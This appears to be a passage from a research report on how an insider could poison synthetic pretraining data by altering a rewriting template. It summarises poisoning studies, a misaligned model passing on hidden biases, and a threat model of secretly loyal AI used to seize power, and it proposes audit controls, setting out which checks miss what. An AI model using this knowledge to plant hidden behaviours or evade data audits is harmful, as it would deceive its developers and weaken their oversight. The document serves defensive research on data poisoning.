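Two studies from 2026 examined what happens after pretraining and got different results. Graf and colleagues found that a general preference mostly faded during instruction tuning, and that larger models kept less of it. Hu and colleagues found that a specific harmful action survived several stages of clean training in models with up to 4 billion parameters, and that larger models showed it more often. When planted text made up 0.1 percent of the tokens, the largest model produced the action at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 percent of test prompts in one setting and on 10.5 percent in another. With only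 2,500 documents, the figure in the second setting fell to 1.4 percent, though this result is based on a single training run. The two studies measured different behaviours, which may explain their opposite findings on model size.

Hu and colleagues did not test mid-training, so it is unknown whether text added at that stage has a stronger or a weaker effect.

The effect of altered documents can depend on their share of the data rather than their number. In the fine-tuning experiment by Draganov and colleagues, 2,000 altered samples among 5,000 had as much effect as 4,000 among 10,000. If broad preferences in pretraining behave the same way, mixing in original text would weaken them by lowering the share of altered documents.

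These results may not carry over to a changed template, because the researchers wrote or generated their documents specifically to produce the effect, and nobody has shown that a rewriting instruction can turn ordinary pages into texts that do the same. There would be enough texts, though. Even if the change affected only one page in 100,000, a single FinePhrase template would produce about 3,400 affected texts.

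*Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025) found that a model trained on poisoned data mostly generates clean text, because an outside attacker cannot control the requests that other developers send to it. This reassuring result does not apply to a changed template, because the person who edits the template writes the request for every page.

### Proving which template ran

Almost every check on the output gets harder as the dataset grows. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that synthetic datasets in general are usually too large to audit completely, so a compromised stage of the pipeline can add examples that nobody sees. The template stays a few hundred words long however many pages it is used to rephrase. Reading it therefore takes less work than checking the output, provided that the developer can prove that the approved text is the one that ran.

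Four controls can provide or support that proof. The costs for hashes and reruns are based on FinePhrase's size and speed, and the other costs are rough estimates.

| Control | Cost | What it can reveal | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of template, model and settings with every record | About 43 GB for 1.35 billion texts | A run that departed from the approved versions | A harmful template or model that someone approved |
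| Approval by a second person | Minutes per change | An instruction without a good reason | A line whose effect neither person foresees |
| Rerun of a sample by a second party | About 11 GPU-hours per million texts | A difference that affects enough texts | Very rare changes; faults in the approved template or model |
| Fixed test pages | A few days to write, then minutes of GPU time per run | Lost facts, doubt or attribution on the subjects covered | Subjects that no test page covers |

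#### Hashes and approval

The hash should cover the complete recipe, including the system message, the sampling settings, the model's weights and the version of the post-processing code. One combined hash takes no more space than a hash of the template alone. If an outside company runs the rewriter, the hash can cover the model's name but not its weights.

The computing platform should create the hash, as with SLSA's provenance records, and refuse production runs whose recipe has no second approval. Reviewers may stop reading closely if they have to approve many small edits, which is another reason to exempt experiments from the rule.

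#### Reruns

In a rerun, someone other than the person who launched the run rewrites a random sample of the source pages with the approved template, model and settings. Because the model samples its output at random, the new texts will not match the stored ones word for word, so the two sets have to be compared statistically. One way is to measure the difference between the sets, then shuffle the labels "stored" and "new" many times and count how often the shuffled sets differ by at least as much. Using the same pages for both sets removes the main weakness of ordinary corpus statistics.

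*Has My System Prompt Been Used?* presents a test that compares texts generated under two system prompts to determine whether someone else's model used a particular prompt. Detecting a changed rewriting template is a different use, so a developer would first have to measure how small a change the test can detect.

The sample can be large. FinePhrase's pipeline produced about 92,000 texts per GPU-hour, so rerunning a million takes less than 0.1 percent of the original computing time. At the speed reported for REWIRE's 70-billion-parameter model, the same amount of text would take about 320 GPU-hours. As in the earlier word-count example, if a feature is already fairly common, a million texts can be enough to detect a change that adds it to 0.1 percent of them, but not to 0.01 percent.

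A related method could work on single texts. With a top-p of 0.9, the rewriter model can generate only tokens on the shortened list of candidates. The second party can run a stored output through the approved model and template and check whether each token was on the list at that point. A text with several tokens outside the list probably came from a different template, model or setting. Checking a text this way is faster than generating it, but it requires the exact source segment and the raw output from before post-processing, and rounding differences between machines will cause some false alarms. This method is inferred from how sampling works, so a developer should measure its error rate before relying on it.

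#### Test pages

Fixed test pages are pages with known contents that go through every run. They might include an opinion with a named speaker, a disputed figure, and a complaint about a public project. Reviewers list in advance what a good rewrite should keep, then compare each run's output with the list and with earlier runs. Repetition matters because a single rewrite may lose a fact by chance. Rewriting 200 test pages 50 times each would take about seven minutes on one GPU at FinePhrase's speed.

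Test pages can also reveal unwanted effects of a template written in good faith, which neither a hash nor a rerun can do. They work best when whoever must vouch for the pipeline chooses the pages and keeps the expected results.

#### An altered rewriter model

A change to the rewriter model is the hardest case. If someone replaces the weights after approval, their hash no longer matches. But if the model already had an unwanted trait when the developer approved it, the hash matches and a rerun produces the same kind of text.

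In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned well-behaved models on harmless-looking stories and code from a misaligned model. The fine-tuned models picked up targeted social biases while largely keeping their general abilities. Cho and colleagues suggest, as a possible step, a scoring method that may help screen such data. Like the other experiments on hidden traits, theirs used fine-tuning, so it does not establish the same risk for pretraining. A developer can still test a candidate rewriter for preferences before approving it, and compare its output on the test pages with an unrelated model's.

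### Whether one person could succeed

Someone able to run production jobs with an unreviewed template would have a good chance of going unnoticed if colleagues checked only the output. Format filters don't examine content, readers see only a tiny sample, and benchmark averages barely change. NVIDIA used the Extract Knowledge prompt on a huge scale, and nobody has published a separate test of its list of disciplines, which indirectly supports this view. The February 2025 change to Grok's prompt shows that it is plausible for someone to have this kind of access.

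There are also good reasons to think that a changed template would be noticed or would have little effect. The program has to send the instruction in readable language, and data teams read outputs while they adjust a pipeline. If a change affects a tenth of the texts and a reader recognises only one in ten of those, someone who reads 1,000 texts will still almost certainly find a case. A change that affects very few texts may have no effect on the finished model, particularly after the rephrased text is mixed with original text and the model is instruction-tuned. The person making the change would also have no published results to help predict the outcome.

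The 250-document finding weakens this second argument as it applies to simple behaviours, and Hu and colleagues' results weaken it for at least one harmful action. The fading that Graf and colleagues measured supports it for broad opinions. None of these studies used a rewriting template, so they are better evidence of what trained models can retain than of what editing one line of a template could achieve.

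Ordinary review would probably stop an obvious template change in a shared file, if the reviewer reads it, but probably not a less obvious change to a single run that leaves no record. A developer can largely prevent such changes from going unnoticed by tying every production run to an approved recipe, because anyone changing the template would then have to persuade or mislead a second person.

How much effort this deserves depends partly on the possible harm. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which Forethought labels a rough research note, discusses the risk that someone uses data poisoning to give advanced AI systems secret loyalties and then seizes power with their help. The experiments on planted text demonstrate nothing close to that scale. But most of the controls take little time or money compared with generating the data, so a developer can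 justify them without accepting the extreme scenario.

A developer could also test whether it would notice a changed template. With management's permission, one person could add a harmless instruction, such as a preference for British spelling, to a trial run without telling the rest of the data team. That person would keep the output out of training and record how long it takes someone to report the change and which check reveals it. The results would be more direct evidence than any published study now provides.
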